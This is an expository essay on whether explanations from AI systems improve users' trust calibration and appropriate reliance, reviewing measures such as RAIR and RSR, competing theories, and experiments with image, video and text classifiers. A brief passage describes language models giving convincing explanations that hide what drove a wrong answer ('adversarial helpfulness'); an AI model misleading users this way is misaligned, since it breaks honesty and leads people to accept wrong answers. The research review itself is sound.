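# Whether Explanations Improve Trust Calibration in Intelligent Systems, and the Ethics of Supplying Them

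## What trust calibration and explanation quality mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that builds and studies systems that show users reasons for their outputs. Much of the work assumes that people can better judge whether to accept an answer when they can see why the system gave it, which is not always true. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations fitted poorly with human logic. Whether explanations help therefore depends largely on the designer, meaning the person, team or company that decides which explanation users see and how it looks.

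A program might label a photograph of a field "cow" and tint the parts of the picture that most influenced its choice. The user then has to decide whether to accept the label. If a cow fills the frame, the user needs no help. The tint matters when the animal is distant or half hidden and the user's own guess may be no better than the program's.

An explanation is anything a system shows a user as the reason for its output, and the tinted picture is one kind. Highlighted regions mark the parts of an image, or the words of a text, that counted most. Feature weights show how far each input, such as income or debts in a loan application, pushed the result up or down. Example-based explanations show cases similar to the one at hand. Written rationales give the reason in sentences. Any of these can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the whole model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues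 (2023) set out this distinction in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Placebic explanations have the form of an explanation but carry no information, such as "labelled cow because the picture met the program's criteria for cows".

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

An explanation might change how the user feels about the program or what the user does with its labels, and one can change without the other. This distinction is older than the current interest in explanations. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed decades of research on people who work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. They began with cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected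 automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit of automation.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. With the photograph program, a questionnaire could record the user's trust, while reliance is whether the user accepts the label. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in doing the job by hand. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available.

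*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of an AI adviser, and showed half of them which words had influenced the advice. Those who saw the highlighted words were more likely to abandon a wrong answer for right advice (38.9% of the time against 29.6%). Their trust ratings hardly differed from the other group's (4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

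Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and they describe appropriateness along several dimensions. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; when it is high, a large drop in performance produces a large drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system in general. One of their proposals for achieving appropriate trust is that designers reveal intermediate results in a form operators can understand, which is close to what explanations now attempt.

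The difference between calibration and the finer-grained qualities matters for explanations. Suppose the photograph program is right three times in four, and the user knows this. The user's trust then matches the program's overall reliability, but that knowledge gives no reason to accept one label and reject another. Doing that takes discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones. Researchers use "trust calibration" for both the overall match and the case-by-case match, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

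Overall calibration hardly requires an explanation, because a designer can simply publish the program's accuracy on test cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests this remedy for users with mistaken beliefs about how often an AI is correct. An explanation could add information about the particular case, but whether that helps depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to recognise, from random ones. If all of a system's errors are random, the user does best to follow it always when it outperforms the user on average and never when it does not, and no explanation can improve on that rule.

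### Faithful and meaningful explanations

Whether a user can discriminate depends partly on the quality of the explanation, and "quality" also has two senses. Faithfulness, which some studies call veracity, fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Meaningfulness is how far the explanation agrees with the reasons a person would recognise, which Nourani and colleagues call its alignment with human logic.

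Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), they hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), they also argue that only faithfulness can be assessed without human judgement. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not measure its faithfulness.

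A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. One such test randomly scrambles the model's internal settings and runs the explanation method again. If the highlighted regions stay the same, they cannot have been explaining the model. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2018. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another test, based on the idea that an observer who reads a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. The observer sees an answer, once with its explanation and once without, and predicts what the model will output when some detail of the question changes. Predictions made with a faithful explanation should be more accurate. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for computing feature weights, build on the same idea by fitting a simple, readable model that imitates the complex one for inputs close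 to the case at hand. When researchers use the prediction task to find out how well users understand a system, they call it forward simulation.

An explanation can be faithful without being meaningful. Suppose the photograph program's developers had trained it on pictures in which nearly every cow stood on grass, so that it learned to answer "cow" when it detected pasture. Given a photograph of a cow on grass, it would label the picture correctly and tint the grass. The explanation would be faithful, because the grass produced the label, but it would look senseless, because people don't identify cows by the ground under them. A user who took the odd tint as a sign of error would reject a correct label. The same reasoning would lead that user to rightly reject the label "cow" on a picture of a horse in a meadow. A user who understood that the program detects pasture could also predict that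 it would fail on a cow on a beach.

If only the explanation changes, so that the program tints the cow's head while still deciding by the grass, the explanation becomes meaningful but is no longer faithful. The user accepts the label and has no warning about the beach. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same point about language models' explanations of their own answers. A model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer, or give a convincing explanation that leaves out what actually drove the answer. Faithfulness alone therefore does not ensure that users will judge the case in front of them better, and meaningfulness alone may make them judge it worse.

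### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Researchers count these cases in several ways.

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions in which the user's final answer matches the advice. But people often agree with advice because they had already reached the same answer, so many experiments ask for a first answer before showing any advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the system's answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used both fractions and added the accuracy of final decisions in cases of initial disagreement, because neither fraction measures whether the advice was good. For example,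 a user who always switches scores 100% on the switch fraction even if the advice is useless.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a measure in two parts, each with its own denominator:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) starts from the cases in which the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the user changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) starts from the cases in which the user's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the user stood firm.

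They illustrate RAIR with a child who has only ever met big dogs and mistakes a very small one for something like a rat. The adviser answers "dog" and highlights the part of the picture that led to this answer. If the child looks again and switches to "dog", that counts as one success for RAIR. Perfect scores on both parts of the measure would require perfect discrimination, which the researchers regard as a theoretical goal.

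Measuring RAIR and RSR separately is useful when an explanation moves them in opposite directions, because a single score would blend the gain with the loss. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations that included examples produced a RAIR 0.3 to 32.9% higher than explanations by features alone, but an RSR 1.0 to 24.6% lower than no explanation. People who saw examples were more willing to accept correction, but also more easily talked out of a right answer.

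The two-part measure also has drawbacks. It discards every case in which the user and system initially agreed, so it can rest on few observations. In the hotel-review experiment, each participant saw only eight reviews with correct advice, and only those the participant had first got wrong counted towards RAIR. The measure also requires users to give an answer before they see the system's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real settings nobody decides before seeing the system's recommendation, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it.

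Researchers do not agree on which measure to use. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments published up to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance, and eight reported under-reliance. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, eight used the agreement fraction, and eight used the switch fraction. The reviewers sort the underlying ideas into a traditional view, based only on the advice and the final decision; Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view; and a less common dominance view, based on whether the technology's influence on the user did good or harm. The choice of view changes what counts as an error. If user and system both start out wrong and the user stays wrong, this is over-reliance under the traditional view, but the appropriateness view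 does not count the case at all because the advice did not change the user's mind.

### How accuracy can rise without better discrimination

Sixteen of those 22 experiments reported accuracy, and accuracy is also the easiest figure to misread. Suppose users must decide, yes or no, whether each photograph shows a cow, with advice from the program. Three numbers fix how often they will be correct: the share of advice that is right (p), the rate at which they follow right advice (r) and the rate at which they follow wrong advice (w). In a yes/no task, rejecting wrong advice always yields the right answer, so

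share of correct decisions = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

| Advice that is right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 75% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

In the top row, users follow 60% of the advice whether it is right or wrong, so they show no discrimination. If an explanation raises both rates to 70%, correct decisions rise from 55% to 60% of the total. This happens because users follow more advice and most of it is right, but they are no better at spotting errors. If the explanation instead leads users to follow 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, accuracy reaches 65% and discrimination improves.

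The bottom two rows repeat the rise in compliance from 60% to 70% with advice that is right only half the time, and accuracy does not improve. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general rule. When users cannot tell right advice from wrong and follow a share A of all of it, their expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A, where p is the share of advice that is right. Ten more points of compliance raise accuracy by five points when advice is right 75% of the time, but lower it when advice is right less than half the time. If the advice is right only 40% of the time, as it might be on unusually hard photographs, the rise from 60% to 70% lowers accuracy from 48% to 46%. If the designer who added the explanation neither intended nor foresaw this harm, it would be called an explainability pitfall.

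The rule also means that users without discrimination can never beat the system they supervise. Their best option is to accept everything, which gives 75% in the example. Even the users in the third row, who do discriminate, fall ten points short of that. To do better than the program alone, they would have to reject its wrong labels at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. For example, if they followed 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, 77.5% of their decisions would be correct.

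The results of a recent experiment resemble the table's second row. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With written explanations, participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and wrong advice 62.3% of the time, up from 60.0%. Their accuracy improved by about three percentage points, but participants in every condition remained less accurate than the advice. The gap between the two rates widened slightly, but the experiment gave no statistical evidence that explanations affected right and wrong advice differently. Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the correctness of the final decision, so by their definition explanations increased it. However, they warn against concluding that people had become better at telling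 good advice from bad.

Terms such as "over-reliance" can mislead in a similar way. If users follow 90% of a program's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and the program alone is correct 75% of the time, the users will be correct 70% of the time. This suggests that they should follow it more. Yet of the 30% of decisions they get wrong, 22.5 points come from accepting wrong advice and only 7.5 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published interpretations of experiments, and they trace it to a definition that fails to separate two problems. To separate them, they imagine an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the user. They then require it to follow the program exactly as often as the real user does, but let it choose the cases. The loss from relying too much or too little is how much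 worse the ideal decision-maker does under this restriction. The loss from poor discrimination is how much worse the real user does than the restricted ideal. They measure both losses by what is at stake in each decision, so a choice between two nearly equal options counts for little.

Differences in measurement probably explain some of the disagreement in the literature on explanations. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier experiments on feature weights for individual outputs. Two found that the weights harmed appropriate reliance, two found that they helped, and one found no effect. The experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so measurement may not be the only cause. But at least one counted only how often people accepted wrong advice, so a general rise in compliance would count as harm. If the advice was usually right, scoring the same behaviour by accuracy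 would have shown a benefit.

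## Why an explanation might help or mislead: the theories

Differences in measurement explain only part of the disagreement. Researchers also differ on what people do with an explanation. People may search it for mistakes, use it to check the answer, or find its presence reassuring and read no further. Each of these responses would have a different effect on which advice they follow.

### Looking for flaws in the explanation

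The usual argument for explanations is that they expose errors. As *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes it, people who see a faulty explanation will examine the answer more carefully and accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who notices this has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. If people generally use explanations this way, then with explanations they should follow wrong advice less often and right advice about as often as before.

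*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives two reasons why this often fails. A system can be wrong for a believable reason. In the paper's example, a program labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible. A system can also be right for a bad reason, like the program that recognises cows by their pasture, and the user may then reject a correct label. Even a user who avoids that mistake has learned only that the explanation is poor, and still has to solve the problem from scratch.

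An odd explanation may also reflect a fault in the explanation method rather than the model. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, compares the user to someone reading a translation from German without knowing German. Methods such as LIME and SHAP translate patterns that people cannot put into words, so the user has no original to compare with the result. Faithfulness tests give researchers a partial check, but a user with a single explanation cannot run them.

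### When an explanation counts as evidence

Error detection can work only if unconvincing explanations accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose the advice is right 75% of the time, so the odds that any one answer is right are 3 to 1. When a convincing explanation appears,

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation).

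Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If the explanation is unconvincing, the same formula uses the shares of right and wrong answers that come with unconvincing explanations.

| Right answers with a convincing explanation | Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Chance the answer is right, if convincing | Chance the answer is right, if unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
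| 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 86% | 50% |

In the top row the ratio is 1, so the explanation should not change the odds that the answer is right. In the bottom row, a convincing explanation has a ratio of 2 and raises those odds from 3:1 to 6:1. An unconvincing one accompanies 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of one third, which lowers the odds to 1:1. Out of 100 answers, 60 of the 75 right ones and 10 of the 25 wrong ones have convincing explanations. So 60 of the 70 answers with convincing explanations are right, compared with only 15 of the 30 with unconvincing ones.

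The average confidence across all 100 answers is still 75%. Users who already know the system's accuracy should therefore become more confident about some answers and less confident about others, with no overall rise. If explanations make these users more confident overall, their calibration has got worse.

Whether the evidence improves decisions depends on the user's own ability. Someone who is right 65% of the time unaided, on easy and hard cases alike, would be right about 79.5% of the time if they accepted the 70 answers with convincing explanations and used their own judgement on the other 30, compared with 75% if they accepted everything. Someone who is right only half the time would gain nothing, because they do no better than the program on those 30 answers.

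The quality of an explanation therefore helps calibration only where it varies with the correctness of the answer and the user can see the variation. If a layperson finds every explanation convincing, the ratio is 1 for that person, even if an expert could tell the explanations apart. Users can also see variation that is unrelated to correctness. A user who assumes the bottom row applies when the top row does will be 86% confident in some answers and 50% confident in others, although all of them are right 75% of the time. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model is correct. A designer who pursues plausibility alone therefore pushes both shares towards 100%, and the ratio towards 1.

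In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a stricter limit. A program computes its explanation from the input and its own output, so the explanation cannot contain anything about the case that is not already in them. An ideal decision-maker who has both, and knows how they relate to the truth, gains nothing from the explanation. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people don't use all the information they have. That assumption is reasonable, because people may understand a complicated case only roughly and find a short list of feature weights easier to use. They may also hold the right beliefs and still choose badly.

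Explanations therefore have little to add where people already use the relevant information. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and most of the explanations contained almost no relevant information that they weren't already using on their own. The effect of explanations on accuracy ranged from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly alone, and explanations raised accuracy by seven to ten points.

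### Checking the answer itself

Fok and Weld think users should examine a program's answer rather than its reasoning, and argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify that answer. In their main example, a program reports that a maze has a route to the exit, and the user can either trust it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the route, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science similarly have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. One is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take exponential time, but checking one requires looking at each connection only once.

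Whether an explanation lets someone verify an answer depends on the task. A valid route drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that it has none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a route to one exit to help little, but the shortest routes to all three to be enough. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review do not show whether the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may give a verdict elsewhere in the text.

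On this account, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. The program could have found the route by any method, as long as the user can check the route. The account also predicts that people can benefit from a very poor adviser. Fok and Weld imagine a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time alone, and who can recognise the program's correct answers, would reach 82% with its help.

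As evidence, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier studies and asked whether people with AI help did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. They did better in all five tasks where the explanations let them check the AI's answer, but in only three of the 24 where the explanations did not. In those three, they also did better when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The fit is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had come out, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction.

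Users have no way to verify many decisions. Nobody can confirm today that a defendant will reoffend next year. Robbins makes a similar point about hiring: even if the chosen candidate does well, a rejected one might have done better. Other decisions are so easy to check that an explanation is unnecessary, as when a user can see for themselves that a system has correctly identified a cow. Explanations can therefore help users verify decisions only in a fairly narrow range of tasks, where the answer is neither obvious nor impossible to check. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, draw the more radical conclusion that qualified experts should test systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, in place of attempts to explain opaque models to users after the fact.

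Guo and colleagues object that verification is too strict a condition. A notice that the program is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't verify any answer, but it may lead users to rely on their own knowledge. The likelihood-ratio example supports this objection, because the user in it does better than the program without confirming any answer. Verification is particularly strong evidence, but weaker evidence can also help.

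### Deciding whether checking is worth the effort

People may not bother to check an explanation even when they could. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as a choice between accepting the advice, doing the task alone, and verifying the advice. People weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, often unconsciously.

They state the argument in words, but a small calculation illustrates it. Suppose a wrong decision costs the user $4 and the advice is right 75% of the time. Accepting everything then costs $1 per decision on average. A check that catches every error is worth making if it takes less than a dollar's worth of effort, leaving aside the work of finding the right answer afterwards. If the advice is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 20 cents. Even careful people should therefore check accurate systems less often.

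Vasconcelos and colleagues use the effort of checking to explain why many experiments found no benefit from explanations. In a reading test, a written explanation can take about as long to read as the passage itself. Estimating the calories in a photographed meal ingredient by ingredient is no easier than judging the whole plate. Neither explanation saves effort, so people have no new reason to check. They predict that explanations will reduce over-reliance more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, and that people will rely less on wrong advice when correct answers pay more. Their maze experiments broadly supported these predictions. They also interpret the designs of Buçinca and colleagues, which make people think before they see an explanation, as another way of changing the effort involved.

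### Taking the explanation as a sign of competence

A user who does not check an explanation still notices that the system gave one. With human advisers this is often useful information, because explaining an answer fluently and at length usually takes some knowledge. A program, however, can attach a fluent explanation to every answer, right or wrong. The presence of an explanation may then be evidence about the program, but it does not help the user judge whether a particular answer is right.

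If people rely on this cue, explanations should make them follow both right and wrong advice more often, and length and polish should matter more than content. An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, summarised by Koch (2026) in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, fits this pattern. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* adopts the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right.

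In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting the words that had influenced the program raised people's accuracy by ten points, and highlighting random words raised it by seven. Since random highlights carry no information about a review, much of the gain probably came from people being more willing to follow a program that was better at the task than they were.

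### Accepting a reason without reading it

People might also respond to the form of a reason without drawing any conclusion about competence. The classic evidence is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached each of 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York, mentioned having either 5 or 20 pages, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. The rest heard an empty, or "placebic", reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

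A placebic reason for using a photocopier, such as having to make copies, adds no information, because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. People who listen to the content should therefore respond as if they had heard no reason, while people who habitually grant favours that come with reasons should respond as if they had heard a real one.

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
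|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour: share who agreed | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour: share who agreed | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people act on habit when little is at stake and start to pay attention when agreeing takes effort.

The groups were very small, and the famous effect is a difference of five people (14 out of 15 against 9 out of 15). *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, puts the effect for small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The difference between the small-favour and large-favour effects is also 33 points, but its standard error is 19, so the data hardly establish that the size of the favour matters.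 The post also criticises popular accounts that present "because" as a magic word and leave out the large favours.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports two later photocopier studies, with 42 and 96 people, that did not reproduce the result, although their wording differed from the original. In another of Folkes's studies, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel sick, so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

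Applying the experiment to software also requires an analogy, because a person can let a stranger go first without believing anything, whereas a user who accepts a wrong label has made a mistake. If the analogy holds, an empty explanation should raise reliance as much as a real one in quick, low-stakes decisions and lose its effect as the stakes rise. The cost-benefit account also predicts more attention at higher stakes, but it does not predict that an empty explanation will work better than none. Researchers have since tested such "placebic" explanations in software directly.

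### Judging one's own ability

To rely on a program well, users also need to know how likely they are to be right themselves. The person in the earlier example, who is right 65% of the time, gains by accepting answers that are 86% likely to be right. If that person believes their own accuracy is 90%, they will reject those answers and stay at 65%. An explanation could correct this belief about their own accuracy without changing what they think of the program.

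*Knowing (Not) to Know* (Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) considers how explanations might affect metacognition, people's monitoring of their own thinking. People rarely know how well they are doing, so they judge by cues such as how easily an answer came to mind or whether something surprised them. They then use that confidence to decide whether to continue or hand the task over. In the paper's example, a loan officer learns that a program gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had considered unimportant. She may begin to doubt her judgement of new clients and leave those cases to the program. That improves her decisions only if her judgement of new clients really was weak.

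In a test of this idea, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted loan repayments. Participants who first saw how the program generally used each piece of information judged their own ability more accurately and delegated to the program more often and more effectively. The effect appeared mainly where the program's reasoning differed from their own, a difference that reduced their overconfidence. The result may not apply to explanations of single answers, because these explanations described the program's general behavior and participants chose whether to delegate before seeing its prediction.

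Explanations could also make people's self-assessments less accurate. Koch suggests that people who read a fluent explanation may mistake reading it for understanding the problem. He predicts that fluent explanations will raise users' confidence more than the accuracy of their self-assessments, while explanations that show how the user's reasoning differs from the program's will improve that accuracy.

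### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these processes could operate at once, in different people or in the same person on different tasks. Experiments could still contradict the theories' claims.

| Account | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Error detection | People follow just as much wrong advice when the explanations beside it are visibly flawed |
| Verification | Explanations that make answers no easier to check still help people tell right from wrong |
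| Cost and benefit | Over-reliance does not fall when checking becomes easier or mistakes become more expensive |
| Competence cue | Adding a fluent but uninformative explanation does not increase reliance |
| Mindless acceptance | An empty reason has no effect when little is at stake, or works just as well when much is |
| Metacognition | People judge their own ability no better after learning that the program reasons differently from them |

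A general rise in reliance is not enough to distinguish the competence cue from mindless acceptance, because both predict it. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the explanation's fluency and the stakes separately. Verification is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can give people problems they cannot check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did this by giving people with only a secondary-school background difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance examination. Half of the AI's answers were right. The paper's figures imply that people who saw only the answer accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones, while people who also saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones.

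That looks like better discrimination without verification, but each group had only 25 people, so the difference may not hold in a larger sample. A defender of verification could also reply that an argument against the answer gave people a specific step to check, even though they could not have solved the problem themselves.

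## Experiments that vary the quality of the explanation

A bad explanation should make people doubt the answer beside it if they check explanations for flaws, but it should raise their trust about as much as a good one if they respond only to the presence of an explanation. Experimenters can test this by showing every group the same right and wrong answers from a system and changing only the explanations. Any reliable difference between groups then comes from the explanations.

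### Explanations that make no sense to people

In their 2019 experiment, Nourani and colleagues showed 60 university students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Half of the students saw labels that were 95% correct, and the other half saw labels that were 70% correct. Within each half, some students saw no explanation, some saw "strong" explanations (red boxes over features such as eyes, ears and paws), and the rest saw "weak" ones (boxes over trees in the background or nondescript patches of fur). In place of a real classifier, the researchers decided which labels would be wrong and drew the boxes by hand. Before the experiment, they checked with other people that the strong boxes looked sensible and the weak ones senseless.

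They then measured how accurate the students thought the system was. Students looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. The share they expected it to get right was the implicit measure of perceived accuracy. Afterwards, the students estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage, which was the explicit measure.

Weak explanations led students to underestimate the system on both measures. On the implicit measure, the type of explanation accounted for 28.5% of the variation in students' errors (F(2, 54) = 12.29, η² = 0.285), and students with weak explanations gave lower figures than both other groups. The effect on the explicit measure was smaller (F(2, 54) = 4.48, η² = 0.130), and the weak group differed reliably only from the group with no explanation. Strong explanations did no better than none on either measure.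 Students who saw no explanation already judged the system's accuracy fairly well, so strong explanations had little room to improve their judgments.

One limit of the experiment is that it measured beliefs about accuracy, which may influence trust and reliance but are not the same as either. The students could also tell cats from dogs themselves, so they didn't need the system's advice and could have counted its mistakes. Strikingly, the boxes changed their estimates anyway, but people who depend on a system's advice might react differently. Finally, the weak boxes were equally likely to appear beside right and wrong labels (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they could not have helped anyone tell the two apart.

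The students' low predictions may also have been sensible. Someone who watches a system recognise dogs by the trees behind them has good reason to expect failures on new photographs with different backgrounds. Nourani and colleagues compared the students' predictions with the system's record on the old photographs, and had no real classifier to try on new ones. The effect was larger for predictions about new photographs than for the overall estimate, which fits this reading but doesn't prove it.

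### Explanations that do not match the model

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, used a real system and a task that people could use help with. The system answered yes/no questions about cooking videos, such as whether a person had cut an orange on a plate. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video below the play bar and listed the actions, objects and places it had detected.

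The researchers recruited 160 people online and divided them into four groups of about 40. One group saw only the videos, a second also saw the system's answers, and a third saw the answers with their genuine explanations. The fourth saw the same answers with explanations that belonged to other questions, which the researchers call "low veracity". Each person answered 20 questions, chosen so that the system was right on 16. After every response, participants saw the correct answer.

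People with genuine explanations made the fewest errors. Those with mismatched explanations made the most, even more than people who had no help from the system. They also agreed with the system least often, although its answers were the same for everyone.

Taken together, the results for errors and agreement imply under-reliance. Let R be the number of the system's 16 right answers that a participant accepted, and W the number of its 4 wrong answers that the participant accepted. Then

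agreements = R + W

correct decisions = R + (4 − W).

The two totals add up to 2R + 4. Both were lower with mismatched explanations than with none, so R must have fallen, which means people rejected more right answers. Both rose with genuine explanations, so those explanations made people accept more right answers. Nourani and colleagues suggest that genuine explanations also helped people catch the system's errors. That may be true, but the rise in both totals does not show it, because W could have risen or fallen.

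Despite these differences in behaviour, the groups' estimates of the system's accuracy did not differ detectably, whether the researchers asked for a percentage or for predictions on 20 new questions. The groups were also equally good at predicting what the system would answer. People with mismatched explanations finished faster than people with no explanations, and Nourani and colleagues think this is because they lost trust and dismissed the system's answers quickly.

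The false explanations may instead have misdirected people's checking, which would fit the unchanged accuracy estimates better. The marked stretches showed people where in the video to look, and someone who jumps to the wrong stretch sees no orange and answers "no" without forming any opinion of the system. Genuine explanations would save people time and prevent errors by directing them to the right stretch, as the verification account predicts. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a loss of trust.

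Readers see all of a short text at once, so highlighted words cannot misdirect them in this way. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked 327 people to identify offensive tweets and kept 286 after attention checks. Each person judged 15 tweets alone and then the same 15 with the help of a classifier. The researchers built three classifiers, which were right about 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. They trained the last one on reversed labels. Participants saw either no explanation, the four words that had mattered most to the classifier, or four random words.

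The researchers also checked that the first set of words was faithful. Given only those four words, each classifier produced the same label as it did for the full tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for four random words.

Because participants judged every tweet twice, the results include the two parts of appropriate reliance that Schemmer and colleagues later formalised. The fourth column below corresponds to relative AI reliance, and the fifth is the opposite of relative self-reliance.

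| Classifier's accuracy | Explanation | Mean trust score (questionnaire) | Wrong first answers corrected by right advice | Right first answers abandoned for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful words | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful words | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |

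With the 76% classifier, random words lowered reported trust and faithful words left it unchanged. With the 97% classifier, reported trust was lower with either kind of explanation than with none. Neither kind raised reported trust in any of the three classifiers. People reported little trust in the 3% classifier whatever explanation they saw (1.9 to 2.0), so faithful explanations did not make a very inaccurate system seem trustworthy on a task people could judge for themselves.

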